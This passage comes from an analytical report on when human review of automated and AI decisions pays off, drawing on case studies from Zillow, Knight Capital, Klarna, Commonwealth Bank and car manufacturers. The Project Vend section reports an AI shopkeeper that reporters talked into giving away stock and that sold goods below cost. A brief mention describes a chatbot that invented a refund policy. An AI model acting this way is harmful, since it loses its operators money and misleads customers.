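Firms gained more when people reviewed only exceptions, as one would expect if most reviews change nothing, but the size of the gap partly reflects which tasks were handled that way. Pereira and colleagues say that firms typically reviewed only exceptions in high-volume work where they could fix mistakes, and required approval for regulated or high-stakes work. The average gain was 80% in field service, where people typically approved every output, and 50% in insurance claims, where they typically reviewed exceptions. The kind of work seems to matter at least as much as the approval rule.

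The study also included only projects that were in regular use and producing measurable value, so a firm that removed review, lost money and cancelled the project would not appear. The 71% is therefore a poor forecast for a firm deciding whether to remove review, even one with similar work.

Productivity can also rise much more than profit. At one technology company, six security analysts handled about 1,500 alerts a month. After an AI system took over the initial sorting, the company processed 40,000 alerts with the equivalent of 1.5 analysts, more than 100 times as many per analyst. But the team had previously concentrated on high-priority alerts, so many of the extra ones were probably worth little. The company also kept all six people and used the time saved for other security work. Its return therefore depends on the value of that work and on how many attacks the system catches or misses,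 which the productivity figure doesn't measure.

Pereira and colleagues cite a finding from the consultancy McKinsey that 65% of companies crediting AI with more than 5% of their operating profit had a defined process for deciding when a person must validate AI output, compared with 23% of other companies. The figures don't measure how much either group reviews. The successful companies may review less than the rest, because such a process also determines when nobody needs to check.

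### EY's link between controls and savings

EY makes the clearest claim of a financial benefit, saying that organisations with connected controls over their agents are more likely to report greater savings. It defines these controls as the ability to monitor most or all of the agents in use, detect problems and recover from them. Only 6% of respondents had all of these. EconoTimes reports that 64% of this group named time or cost savings on tasks as a leading benefit of agents, compared with 39% of other respondents.

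That comparison is based on how many organisations listed savings among the main benefits, not on how much they saved. A firm that saves $1 million and gains little else would be counted, while one that saves $10 million but values faster product launches more might not be.

The 6% is about 105 respondents, so a 25-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Experience with AI is a more plausible explanation. Suppose 70% of experienced firms and 35% of inexperienced firms name savings as a leading benefit, whether or not they have controls. If 83% of the firms with controls are experienced, but only 12% of the others are, then 64% of firms with controls and 39% of the others will name savings. This invented example reproduces EY's gap even though controls have no effect in it.

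Savings could also come first, since a successful project gives a firm the money and motive to build better controls. The same person reported both the controls and the benefits, and an executive who is proud of the company's AI programme may overstate both. EY sells advice on AI, so it has an interest in the result.

Even if the controls did produce savings, this would not show that human review saves money, because the savings might come from dropping approvals that the controls had made unnecessary. Reversing wrong payments quickly, for example, lowers the loss from them (L), so there is less need to approve payments in advance. Of the organisations with controls, 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of those without controls. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46% and 24%.

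The survey's data on errors have a similar problem. Among organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of those with controls said they had stopped every such action from taking effect, compared with 62% of the rest. But an organisation with poor monitoring won't notice some of the mistakes that got through, so the 62% could be too high and the benefit of controls could be larger than the 15-point gap.

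In EY's survey, 99% of organisations reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that needed someone to intervene or repair the damage. EY did not measure how serious these were, so a typing error in an internal report and a large payment to the wrong supplier could both count. A firm therefore can't use the figure to estimate L.

A company introducing such controls could learn more from its own records than from EY's comparison. It could first add the controls for a random half of its teams, leave the approval rules unchanged, and compare the full cost of the work, including repairs, between the two halves. This would measure the controls' effect on cost. It could later remove the approval requirement for a random subset of the teams with controls to measure what human review still adds.

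## Large losses from automated pricing, valuation and trading

EY's survey counted problems with AI agents but didn't measure their cost. Company filings and court records do show the losses from two older failures. In 2021 the property website Zillow wrote $304 million off the value of homes it had bought with the help of pricing software, and closed its home-buying business. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software update.

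Reviewing individual decisions would probably have prevented little of either loss. Zillow needed a limit on how many homes it bought while its forecasts were unreliable. Knight needed a second person to check the update and an automatic way to stop trading.

### How Zillow bought homes

Zillow began buying homes in 2018 through a service called Zillow Offers. The company made owners cash offers, repaired the homes and put them back on the market. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2022), an order from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, describes how Zillow set its offers. The judge was deciding whether a lawsuit by Zillow's investors could go ahead, and therefore treated their allegations as true.

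The process started with the Zestimate, Zillow's software estimate of a home's current value. A pricing expert visited the home and adjusted the figure. Other software then predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. In February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate as its initial offer in some markets, without a pricing expert.

Zillow aimed to stay within two percentage points of break-even on its homes rather than bet on house prices. To do this, it had to predict prices three to six months ahead, as Zillow Group (2021) explained on an earnings call. In early 2021, prices rose faster than its models predicted. Zillow missed its purchase targets, and the homes it sold in the second quarter earned 5.76% above break-even.

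According to the 2022 order, Zillow responded with "Project Ketchup", an effort to catch up with competitors such as Opendoor. Managers raised offers by an average of 4–8%, to well above the prices that the software and the pricing analysts had indicated. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2024), a later order in the case, puts the increases at up to 7% and adds that purchases more than doubled in one quarter.

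Zillow also cut what it paid contractors for renovations. Many of them turned down the work, and unsold homes piled up. In the third quarter Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). BloombergQuint reports that analysts at KeyBanc, an investment bank, found that two-thirds of the Zillow listings they studied were priced below what Zillow had paid, by an average of 4.5%.

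On 2 November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its more than 6,400 jobs. The first three figures below come from Zillow Group's *Form 8-K* (2021), a filing to the US markets regulator, and the fourth comes from Bishop (2026), *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*.

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| **Write-down on homes already bought** | $304.4 million |
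| **Expected losses on homes under contract** | $240–265 million |
| **Expected cost of closing the business** | $175–230 million |
| **Settlement with investors, awaiting court approval** | $212.5 million |

These figures total $930 million to $1.01 billion, though the middle two are forecasts. Zillow Group's *Zillow 4Q21 Shareholder Letter* (2022) reports that the remaining homes sold faster and on better terms than the company had projected.

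### The dispute over the cause

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed forecasting. On the Zillow Group call, he said the return per home had fallen from 5.76% above break-even in the second quarter to an expected 5–7% below it in the fourth. He thought Zillow could fix its forecasts in most markets. But the business needed to be far larger to make a steady profit, and a similar error at 10 or 20 times the size could have endangered the company.

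Chief financial officer Allen Parker's account on the same call also points to a rush to grow. Zillow decided to buy homes faster when its forecasts were already failing to keep up with rising prices. Price growth then slowed, leaving Zillow with homes it had overpaid for.

The investors focused on what Zillow had told them about its models. Jaeger's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) argues that Zillow credited the surge in purchases to better pricing models three months before admitting that it couldn't forecast prices accurately. Zillow Group's *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026) refers to the manual increases without denying them, and maintains that the models had improved, though not enough to make the business viable.

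The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal in October 2026 (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*), and the settlement followed three weeks later. If a court approves the settlement, no trial will establish how much the managers' increases contributed.

Based on the figures above, the return per home fell by 11 to 13 percentage points between the second and fourth quarters. If managers added 4–8% to offers, that would explain roughly a third to three-quarters of the fall. Slower price growth and the cost of holding unsold homes could explain the rest. Fortune (2022) reports that analysts thought the software's own valuations were inflated, which would make the managers' share of the fall smaller.

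Zillow's increases to its offers may have looked reasonable at the time. Its homes were earning almost 6% above break-even, so adding 6% to offers would have brought that margin to about zero, its target. But the increases left no room for a slowdown, and Zillow made them while doubling its purchases.

Zillow is a poor example of what happens when a firm removes people from a decision, because experts had adjusted many of the valuations and managers then raised the offers. These increases applied across whole markets, unlike the overrides at Zalando, which category managers chose product by product.

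### What could have limited Zillow's loss

A pricing expert who visits a home can notice a damp basement or a noisy road, but has no special knowledge of what buyers across the country will pay in six months. Zillow's forecasting error affected thousands of homes at once, so even an excellent reviewer of individual homes would have missed most of it. In the formula for the value of review, q would have been close to zero for this kind of error.

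A limit on unsold homes would have worked better. Zillow could have stopped making offers once it held a set number, or once resale prices fell below a set margin over cost. A sudden rise in the share of owners accepting its offers could also have triggered a pause, because it may mean that the offers are too high. Inman (2021) relays an anonymous employee's account that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer in southern California, when executives wanted 50–60%. "No one pumped the brakes," the employee said. (Barton's figure for all serious sellers was about 10%, so the employee was probably counting a narrower group.)

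When Zillow announced the closure, it could still have avoided some of the loss by cancelling the purchases under contract, which the company could do "without significant penalty", according to the Zillow Group filing. Those homes accounted for about 45% of the expected losses on homes, but Zillow planned to buy them anyway. Cancelling would have let down thousands of owners, some of whom had probably committed to buying another home. If Zillow had stopped making new offers a few weeks earlier, it would not have faced that choice for many of these homes.

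Owners also know more about their homes than the software does, and reviewers are more useful against this problem. Mind Matters (2021) points out that owners can take advantage of what they know even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose two homes are each worth $400,000, and the software values one at $380,000 and the other at $420,000. If the company offers those amounts and only the second owner accepts, it overpays by $20,000 on the one home it buys. The effect is weaker in practice because some owners will take a lower price for a quick sale.

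Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru (2020) found in *Why Is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?* that companies like Zillow earned a margin of about 5% between buying and selling homes. The companies kept to markets where homes sell quickly and are easy for software to value. A careful inspection reduces the risk of overpaying but takes time, and speed is the main thing these companies offer. With a margin that thin, raising offers by 4–8% could wipe out the whole profit.

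One compromise is to have people review only some decisions. Orchard, which helps owners sell one home and buy another, used automated valuations about 70% of the time, The Real Deal (2021) reports. People stepped in for the rest, including when there were too few comparable homes. This should catch unusual properties, but not a forecast that is wrong for every home in a city.

Opendoor's record suggests that Zillow's loss was avoidable in 2021, but that the business of buying and reselling homes carries the risk of such losses. Opendoor bought about 15,000 homes in the third quarter of 2021, over 50% more than Zillow, without a comparable write-down. A year later, after mortgage rates had risen sharply, it wrote down the value of its homes by $573 million in one quarter. Opendoor stayed in business, but it lost about $1.4 billion in 2022.

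### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. One of its systems took customers' orders and split each into smaller ones to send to the market. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how that system failed. (The SEC is the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled without admitting or denying its findings.)

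The fault began years earlier. Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it from sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange would launch on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

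When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the new orders switched on Power Peg, which kept sending small orders because it no longer had a working counter. From 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 shares. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

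Nobody could have reviewed these trades individually, since the system made about 1,500 a second. The SEC's order identifies several other checks that were missing or inadequate:

| Missing check | What it could have done |
|---|---|
| **Retesting Power Peg in 2005** | Revealed that the counter no longer worked |
| **A second technician for the update** | Found the server without the new code |
| **Treating error emails as alerts** | Given up to 90 minutes' warning before the market opened |
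| **Comparing orders sent with orders received** | Detected the flood of duplicates |
| **A company-wide limit that blocks new orders** | Stopped trading once the positions grew too large |
| **Instructions on when to disconnect** | Ended the trading while staff looked for the fault |

The clearest warning came from 97 emails that Knight's systems sent to staff, starting at about 8:01 that morning. The emails mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them.

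Senior staff noticed large positions building up when the market opened. Their monitoring tool showed the positions but not the limits, ran slowly when trading was heavy and could not block orders. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading.

An automatic limit could have ended the problem quickly. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second and $100 million after about 40 seconds. A company-wide limit of $100 million would then have kept the loss to about $7 million, assuming the loss rose in proportion to the positions.

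Human intervention made the failure worse. While the system was still trading, staff looking for the cause removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began running Power Peg too. People who can change a system but have no emergency instructions may do more harm than good, especially when the firm is losing $10 million a minute.

Having a second technician review the update, rather than the trades, would have cost $50, assuming half an hour's work at $100 an hour. If the review always prevented such losses, it would pay for itself as long as at least one update in nine million would otherwise cause a loss this large.

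That calculation benefits from hindsight, because Knight couldn't have known which of many possible checks it would need. In October 2011 one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by mistakenly using test data to quote prices. Knight fixed that system without checking whether others could also send bad orders. A company-wide limit is valuable because it works against faults nobody has anticipated.

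The fine was small compared with the trading loss. In October 2013, the SEC announced a $12 million settlement in the first case under the market-access rule (SEC, 2013). Knight had merged with a rival, GETCO, that July.

### An AI shopkeeper

Anthropic tested automated pricing on a much smaller scale when it let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month (*Project Vend*, 2025). The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, provided people to restock the shelves.

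The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. The biggest drop came when the model bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. It didn't accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic used newer models and gave them better tools, including an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. It also required the shopkeeper to look up prices and delivery times before quoting a customer. Because Anthropic changed several things at once, the improvement can't be credited to any one of them, although Anthropic considered the required procedures among the most important.

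Another version, which Anthropic and Andon Labs set up in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, did much worse. Reporters persuaded it to give away most of its stock, including a PlayStation, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Reporters and Anthropic's staff enjoyed trying to fool the shopkeeper, so ordinary customers would probably cause smaller losses. But any shop that bargains by chat has the same problem as a company buying homes by algorithm, because the people they deal with will look for mistakes and accept only the ones that favour them.

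Having a person approve every sale would make little sense, because even a one-minute check would cost about 40 cents, a large part of the profit on a $3 drink. A rule that blocks sales below cost would have prevented the losses on the metal cubes for almost nothing, as long as the software had the right cost. Requiring a person's approval for unusual purchases would have stopped the shop from buying the PlayStation, and a shop this size makes few enough unusual purchases for a person to check.

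In the second phase, Anthropic instead used a second AI agent as the supervisor. It acted as chief executive and decided on the shopkeeper's requests to be generous to customers. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the supervisor approved roughly eight requests for every one it refused, and refunds tripled. The shop started making money, but Anthropic suspected that this happened despite the supervisor.

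## Firms that pulled back from AI-only customer service

Customer-service chatbots usually answer without human review. Several firms that expected chatbots to replace service staff have since brought people back or cancelled job cuts. Two of the best-known are Klarna, a Swedish payments company, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia.

Both firms kept their AI, so neither case is good evidence that automating routine questions loses money. Klarna's chief executive admitted that the company had put too much weight on cost, and the bank misjudged how many staff it would still need.

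### Klarna from 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 Klarna, which lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, announced the first month's results from an assistant built on OpenAI's technology (reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). Klarna said the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11 and were as satisfied as they were with human agents. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

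The figure of 700 implies about 3,300 conversations per agent per month, or roughly three minutes each. A person handling several simple chats at once could probably keep up that pace, so the figure is not obviously inflated.

In December 2024 Klarna said it had hired nobody for a year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that he promised customers could always reach a person.

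Klarna began acting on this promise with only two new freelance agents. It was testing what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber type of setup", in which agents choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. A spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first" and, apart from these freelancers, was still not replacing employees who left. OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reports that Siemiatkowski soon disputed the headlines about a retreat and said Klarna was giving AI more service work.

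By November 2025, Siemiatkowski said the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025). In early 2026 he described a service in which AI answers the easy questions and human help is a "VIP experience". Klarna was recruiting some of its agents from among its customers and wanted to depend less on outsourcing companies, according to Customer Experience Dive. He also expected Klarna's workforce to shrink from 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% of employees leave each year, according to Fortune (2026).

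Klarna's reversal was therefore only partial, and its service had never relied entirely on AI. When the technology writer Gergely Orosz tried the assistant in 2024, it recited the company's help documents and quickly passed him to human support. In 2025, Klarna mainly made a firmer promise that customers could reach a person and changed how it staffed that support.

This kind of human option resembles selective review, except that the customer chooses which cases a person sees. It costs little because most customers never use it, but it only catches mistakes that customers notice. A customer who believes a chatbot's invented refund policy, as an Air Canada passenger did, has no reason to ask for a person until the refund doesn't arrive.

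### How much Klarna saved

Klarna's $60 million figure is an estimate, because nobody can observe what the company would have spent without the assistant, but its accounts show what it actually spent on customer service and operations. The annual figures below come from its share prospectus, as reported by Fintech Takes (2025), and the later ones from Klarna (2025) and Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026).

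| Period | Customer service and operations | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| **2022** | $287 million | – |
| **2023** | $240 million | −16% |
| **2024** (assistant launched in February) | $203 million | −15% |
| **Third quarter of 2025** | $53 million | +20% |
| **First half of 2026** | $112 million | +10% |

Klarna's costs fell by $47 million in the year before it launched its AI assistant and by $37 million in the year after. Fintech Takes concludes that generative AI may have contributed less than Klarna's publicity suggested. Klarna was evidently saving money in other ways in 2023, and some of those savings may have continued into 2024. But Klarna may already have made the easiest cuts, in which case the assistant could account for most of the 2024 fall.

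Costs have risen since then, partly because the company has grown. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent 14% more on customer service and operations than a year earlier. The number of active customers grew by 8%, so the cost per customer rose by about 5%. Revenue grew by 27%, but it is a poor guide to the amount of service work because more than half of the increase came from interest and from selling loans.

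Exchange rates explain part of that rise. Customers also used Klarna for more things, and the number of active users of its payment card rose from 1.3 million to 6.5 million. The assistant may still be saving a lot of money, but no one can confirm the $60 million from the accounts.

That estimate also omits any customers who left because of poor service. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that Klarna had focused on cost without considering the longer-term effect on customers, who eventually get fed up and leave.

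Klarna earns about $34 a year in revenue from each active customer and keeps about $14 after processing payments, covering bad loans and borrowing money. At that rate, losing roughly 4.2 million customers, or 3.5% of the total, would cost $60 million a year and cancel the saving if the $60 million is a yearly figure. If it is the total saved since the launch, losing about 2% would cancel the yearly saving. Klarna could have lost that many customers while its total number of customers still grew.

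### Equal satisfaction with unequal questions

Klarna reported no drop in customer satisfaction after the launch. In November 2025 it said that satisfaction with the assistant was "on-par" with that for human agents. This seems inconsistent with Siemiatkowski's admission of lower quality, but the assistant could give worse service and still score equally if it gets the easier questions.

Take an invented example in which customers rate human help 4.6 out of 5 on easy questions and 4.0 on hard ones. If the firm gives all the easy questions to an AI that scores 4.0, the AI matches the human agents, who now handle only hard questions, but customers with easy questions are less satisfied than before. Leggett says Klarna's customers complained of generic answers and of an assistant that couldn't handle complicated problems.

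Klarna's later performance figures may not be new evidence either. In May 2025 a spokesperson told Customer Experience Dive that the assistant handled two-thirds of inquiries, had cut repeat issues by 25% and had improved response times by 82%. All three figures match the assistant's first-month results from 2024, with the 82% corresponding to a fall from 11 minutes to 2.

To find out whether the AI is as good as a person, a firm could randomly assign similar questions to one or the other. It could then compare how often customers come back with the same problem and how many are still customers a year later.

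### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs. It said a new AI "voice bot", which answers phone calls, had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

The Finance Sector Union said that calls were in fact increasing. Managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones, according to the union's account in Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. In August the bank admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that it still needed the 45 roles. It kept the voice bot, but apologised to the workers and let them stay, move to another job in the bank or take redundancy.

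The union was campaigning against the cuts, so its account of the workload is not neutral evidence, but the bank's decision to keep the jobs makes the account more believable.

Even a real fall of 2,000 calls would probably not have justified removing 45 people. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, or a week's work for nine people. Allowing for breaks, training and gaps between calls, the bank might have needed 15 fewer people. The fall would account for all 45 jobs only if each call lasted about half an hour. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45, but its public explanation looks weak.

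The 45 jobs were also only about 2% of the bank's 2,400 contact-centre staff. A 2% rise in calls for an unrelated reason, such as a change in interest rates or a wave of scams, would have cancelled the saving. The bot could therefore have worked as planned while the remaining staff got busier.

Keeping all 45 people for another three months would have cost the bank little. If each job cost A$90,000 a year, the total would have been about A$1 million, and the bank makes more than A$10 billion in profit a year. By then it would have had a better idea of whether the fall in calls would last. A firm can also test a smaller team before cutting any jobs by moving some agents to other work and watching whether queues grow.

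### Fast food, cosmetics and software support

McDonald's went further than either company by ending its three-year trial of an AI system for taking drive-through orders in 2024. Ivanova reports that the system's mistakes included trying to add bacon to ice cream and giving one customer an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets.

Mistakes like these usually cost the restaurant little, because the customer notices them before paying. The staff time still needed may have been the bigger problem. The company said in 2021 that about one order in five needed help from staff in an early test at ten Chicago restaurants. A worker who has to step in every few minutes can't easily do another job, so the restaurant saves much less than four-fifths of that person's time.

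L'Oréal used AI mainly to make its human advisers faster. Issuing a discount code used to take an adviser about 15 screens and ten minutes, but now the adviser types a request. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that handling time fell by 64%.

If L'Oréal's 64% saving in staff time held for every case, it would save about as much time as giving two-thirds of cases to a chatbot. It might save more, because the cases a chatbot can finish alone are usually short. The firm would also keep a person on each case who could notice mistakes.

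Some of L'Oréal's gain probably came from fixing a bad process. Ten minutes is a very long time to issue a discount code, and a single well-designed screen might have saved much of that time without AI. A company whose software is already quick to use should expect a smaller gain.

The software company Salesforce says it has gained from automating much of its customer support. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said AI agents had let it cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The next month, the company said it was saving $100 million a year on customer support.

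That is $25,000 for each job removed, less than a support worker usually costs in the United States. The AI costs money to run, and Salesforce still had to pay some of the workers because it moved them to other departments. Salesforce also sells the AI agents it used, so its support department helps advertise them. Like Klarna's estimate, the saving on support costs doesn't include revenue lost if worse service drives customers away.

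### How common reversals are

Most customer-service departments attribute no job cuts to AI, so they have none to reverse. The research firm Gartner surveyed 275 service leaders, and 21% said their organisations had reduced the number of human agents because of AI. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that these organisations cut their workforce by an average of 16.7% over 18 months.

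If every organisation counts equally, this is an average cut of about 3.5% across the sample. The effect on jobs could be larger, because 45% of the leaders reported a hiring freeze and 39% were moving agents to other parts of the business. A hiring freeze is easier to reverse than layoffs, since the firm can start hiring again without having paid severance.

Another 7% of leaders said their organisations had rehired people after earlier cuts, and 11% planned to do so within 18 months. If all of the 7% had cut staff because of AI, a third of the organisations that made AI-related cuts have already rehired. That estimate is based on only about 58 organisations and has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. It could also be too high, because some of the "previous reductions" may not have been related to AI.

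Gartner predicts that half of the companies that cut service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027. Its analyst Kathy Ross warns of a "cut fast, rehire later" trap, in which firms reduce staff based on what they expect AI to do. Gartner sells advice on avoiding such mistakes, so it benefits if firms worry about them, but its explanation fits the Commonwealth Bank's case.

The survey doesn't measure how complete the reversals were. An organisation that cut 100 people and rehired two counts the same as one that rehired all 100. Klarna's two freelancers would probably have counted as a reversal.

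A 2025 survey by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, covered whole companies rather than just customer service. In it, 39% of business leaders said they had made employees redundant because of AI, and more than half of those leaders said they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies. Some may still have believed the firm needed fewer staff, but thought they had let the wrong people go or handled the process badly.

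The surveys' sponsors also have commercial interests in the subject. Orgvue sells help in deciding which jobs to cut. Other rehiring surveys come from Robert Half, a recruitment agency, and SHL, which sells tests for job applicants. Both can earn more when companies hire.

Firms may cut staff too early partly because they fear being left behind. Ivanova describes an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which 64% said this fear led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefits. Only one in four AI projects had delivered the return the company expected. The survey covered AI projects of all kinds, so its success rate may not apply to customer service. IBM also sells both AI and advice on using it.

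### Why headlines and company claims both mislead

Reversals are overrepresented in press coverage because a company that replaces staff with AI and then apologises makes a better story than one whose chatbot keeps answering delivery questions. Suppose that 1,000 firms automate their customer service and 70 later bring people back. If newspapers cover half of the reversals but only 1% of the other firms, about four in five of the firms they cover will be ones that reversed.

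The stories can also exaggerate what happened. Information Age says IBM rehired after replacing much of its human resources division with AI. IBM's chief executive had told the Wall Street Journal in May 2025 that AI had replaced a few hundred human resources workers and that the company had hired more programmers and salespeople. Those hires expanded other departments and don't suggest that the automation failed.

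Some reversals never reach the press. The Commonwealth Bank's became public because the bank had announced its cuts and the workers had a union to publicise the dispute. A firm that outsources its customer service can order more hours of staff time the next month without disclosing that its chatbot fell short.

Company announcements have the opposite bias, toward good results. Firms have reason to publish good results, especially if they want to sell shares or software, and usually keep quiet about bad ones. Klarna made its strongest claims for AI while preparing for its September 2025 stock-market listing. Leggett wonders how much of its reported saving was about managing appearances before the listing.

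Firms also choose the starting point for their comparisons. Klarna (2026) credits AI with helping it double its revenue since the end of 2022 while cutting operating expenses by 8% and its workforce by 49%. The assistant launched more than a year after that date, so the comparison includes the $47 million fall in service costs before the launch.

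## Over-automation and its reversal in car manufacturing

Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank published too little to show what their reversals were worth. Carmakers have been automating for much longer, and researchers have measured labour hours and defects in dozens of their plants. Some highly automated plants perform very well, but automation explains less of the difference in performance between plants than one might expect.

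Most factory robots do manual work rather than make decisions, so carmakers' experience with them is only indirect evidence about human review. It is most relevant to inspecting work, stopping a faulty process and finding out what went wrong.

### Tesla's Model 3 line

Most car plants use robots to weld bodies. For the Model 3, its first mass-market car, Tesla also planned to automate much of the battery production and final assembly, for which carmakers still relied mainly on people.

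Tesla originally aimed to make 5,000 cars a week by December 2017 (DW, 2017). It then moved the date to late March 2018 (Tesla, 2017) and reached that rate only around the end of June. The 2017 figures come from Fortune (2017) and the March figures from Fortune (2018).

| Period | Target at the time | Cars built |
|---|---|---|
| **Third quarter of 2017** | 1,500 | 260 |
| **One week at the end of March 2018** | 2,500 (lowered from 5,000) | 2,020 |
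| **One week at the end of June 2018** | 5,000 | About 5,000 |

The first bottleneck was the line that made battery modules. RenewEconomy reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said a subcontractor had "really dropped the ball" there. By April he was blaming Tesla's own plan. "Excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake," he wrote on Twitter, adding that "humans are underrated" (reproduced in Fortune, 2018).

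In a letter to shareholders, Tesla (2018) admitted to "adding too much automation too quickly". It had brought back manual or partly manual work on sections of the battery module line, part of the system that moved materials, and two steps of final assembly. It had also scrapped a complex network of conveyor belts.

Musk gave the best-known example on Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018). A robot with a vision system was meant to place fibreglass mats on top of battery packs. It often misplaced the mats or failed to pick them up, and the line kept breaking down. Tesla then tested a car without the mats and found the cabin was no noisier, so the mats were unnecessary. Musk said the engineers who kept the robot running cost far more than people placing the mats by hand would have.

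Tesla kept most of its automation, so removing robots explains only part of the recovery in production. Robots did nearly all the work in the body shop, which could already handle more than 3,000 cars a week, and a fully automated section of battery module production ran at a similar pace. The time needed to make a battery pack fell from seven hours to under 70 minutes in three weeks, and Musk credited simpler lines, redesigned parts and suggestions from staff.

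The closest thing to a controlled comparison at Tesla is between its two final-assembly lines. The first relied on hundreds of robotic lifters to bring parts to the cars, but they broke down too often. Tesla quickly built a second, simpler line, modelled on the one for its older cars. In its next letter, Tesla (2018) described quality and production cost on the two lines as "roughly equal". It gave no figures, and the first line was still having problems, but the extra automation hadn't yet made the car cheaper to assemble.

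### Small savings and expensive stoppages

The possible saving was small to begin with. By Tesla's account, final assembly made up only about 3% of the cost of a Model 3, excluding the parts themselves. Suppose a car sells for $50,000 and costs $40,000 to make. Final assembly then costs $1,200, and halving it would save $3 million a week at 5,000 cars. If trouble with the machines holds production to 2,000 cars, the company misses out on $30 million of gross profit that week. A single bad week cancels ten weeks of savings. (Tesla had more than 450,000 reservations, so it probably postponed much of this profit rather than losing it.)

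A long line of machines also stops more often than any one machine does. Tesla's final assembly had just under 50 steps. If each of 50 steps works 99% of the time, and any failure stops the whole line, the line runs 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it runs 95% of the time. Carmakers can keep a small stock of half-finished cars between sections so that one failure doesn't stop the whole line, but this takes space and ties up money.

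### General Motors and the plant studies

General Motors made a similar bet in the 1980s under its chief executive, Roger Smith, buying robots to try to catch up with Japanese carmakers. Its new Detroit-Hamtramck plant opened in 1985 with about 260 of them. The Wall Street Journal reported the next year that some had been spraying paint on each other instead of the cars.

That story covers only the early troubles of one plant. Maryann Keller's *Rude Awakening* (1989) shows the larger scale of GM's spending, reporting that a finance executive told colleagues the roughly $35 billion GM planned to invest between 1986 and 1989 would be enough to buy Toyota and Nissan. Only part of that money was for automation. GM's share of the American market fell from about 45% to about 35% over the decade, but unpopular cars also contributed, so the decline doesn't measure the return on the robots.

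The International Motor Vehicle Program, a research project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected better evidence by comparing assembly plants around the world. In *Triumph of the Lean Production System* (1988), John Krafcik, one of the project's researchers, found that a plant's performance was related to which company owned it but not to the plant's level of technology.

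Womack, Jones and Roos (1990) published results from a larger set of plants in *The Machine That Changed the World*. The table gives their 1989 averages for makers of mass-market cars. The hours are adjusted for differences in the amount of work each plant does. The defects are assembly defects that owners reported in the first three months.

| | Japanese plants in Japan | Japanese plants in North America | American plants in North America | Plants in Europe |
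|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Labour hours per car** | 16.8 | 21.2 | 25.1 | 36.2 |
| **Defects per 100 cars** | 60 | 65 | 82 | 97 |
| **Welding steps automated** | 86% | 85% | 76% | 77% |
| **Painting steps automated** | 55% | 41% | 34% | 38% |
| **Final-assembly steps automated** | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| **Workers in teams** | 69% | 71% | 17% | 0.6% |

Plants in Japan needed the fewest hours to build a car, and they had automated more of their welding and painting than plants elsewhere. But they had automated hardly any final assembly, the area where Tesla struggled nearly 30 years later. European plants had automated the most final assembly and had the worst results.

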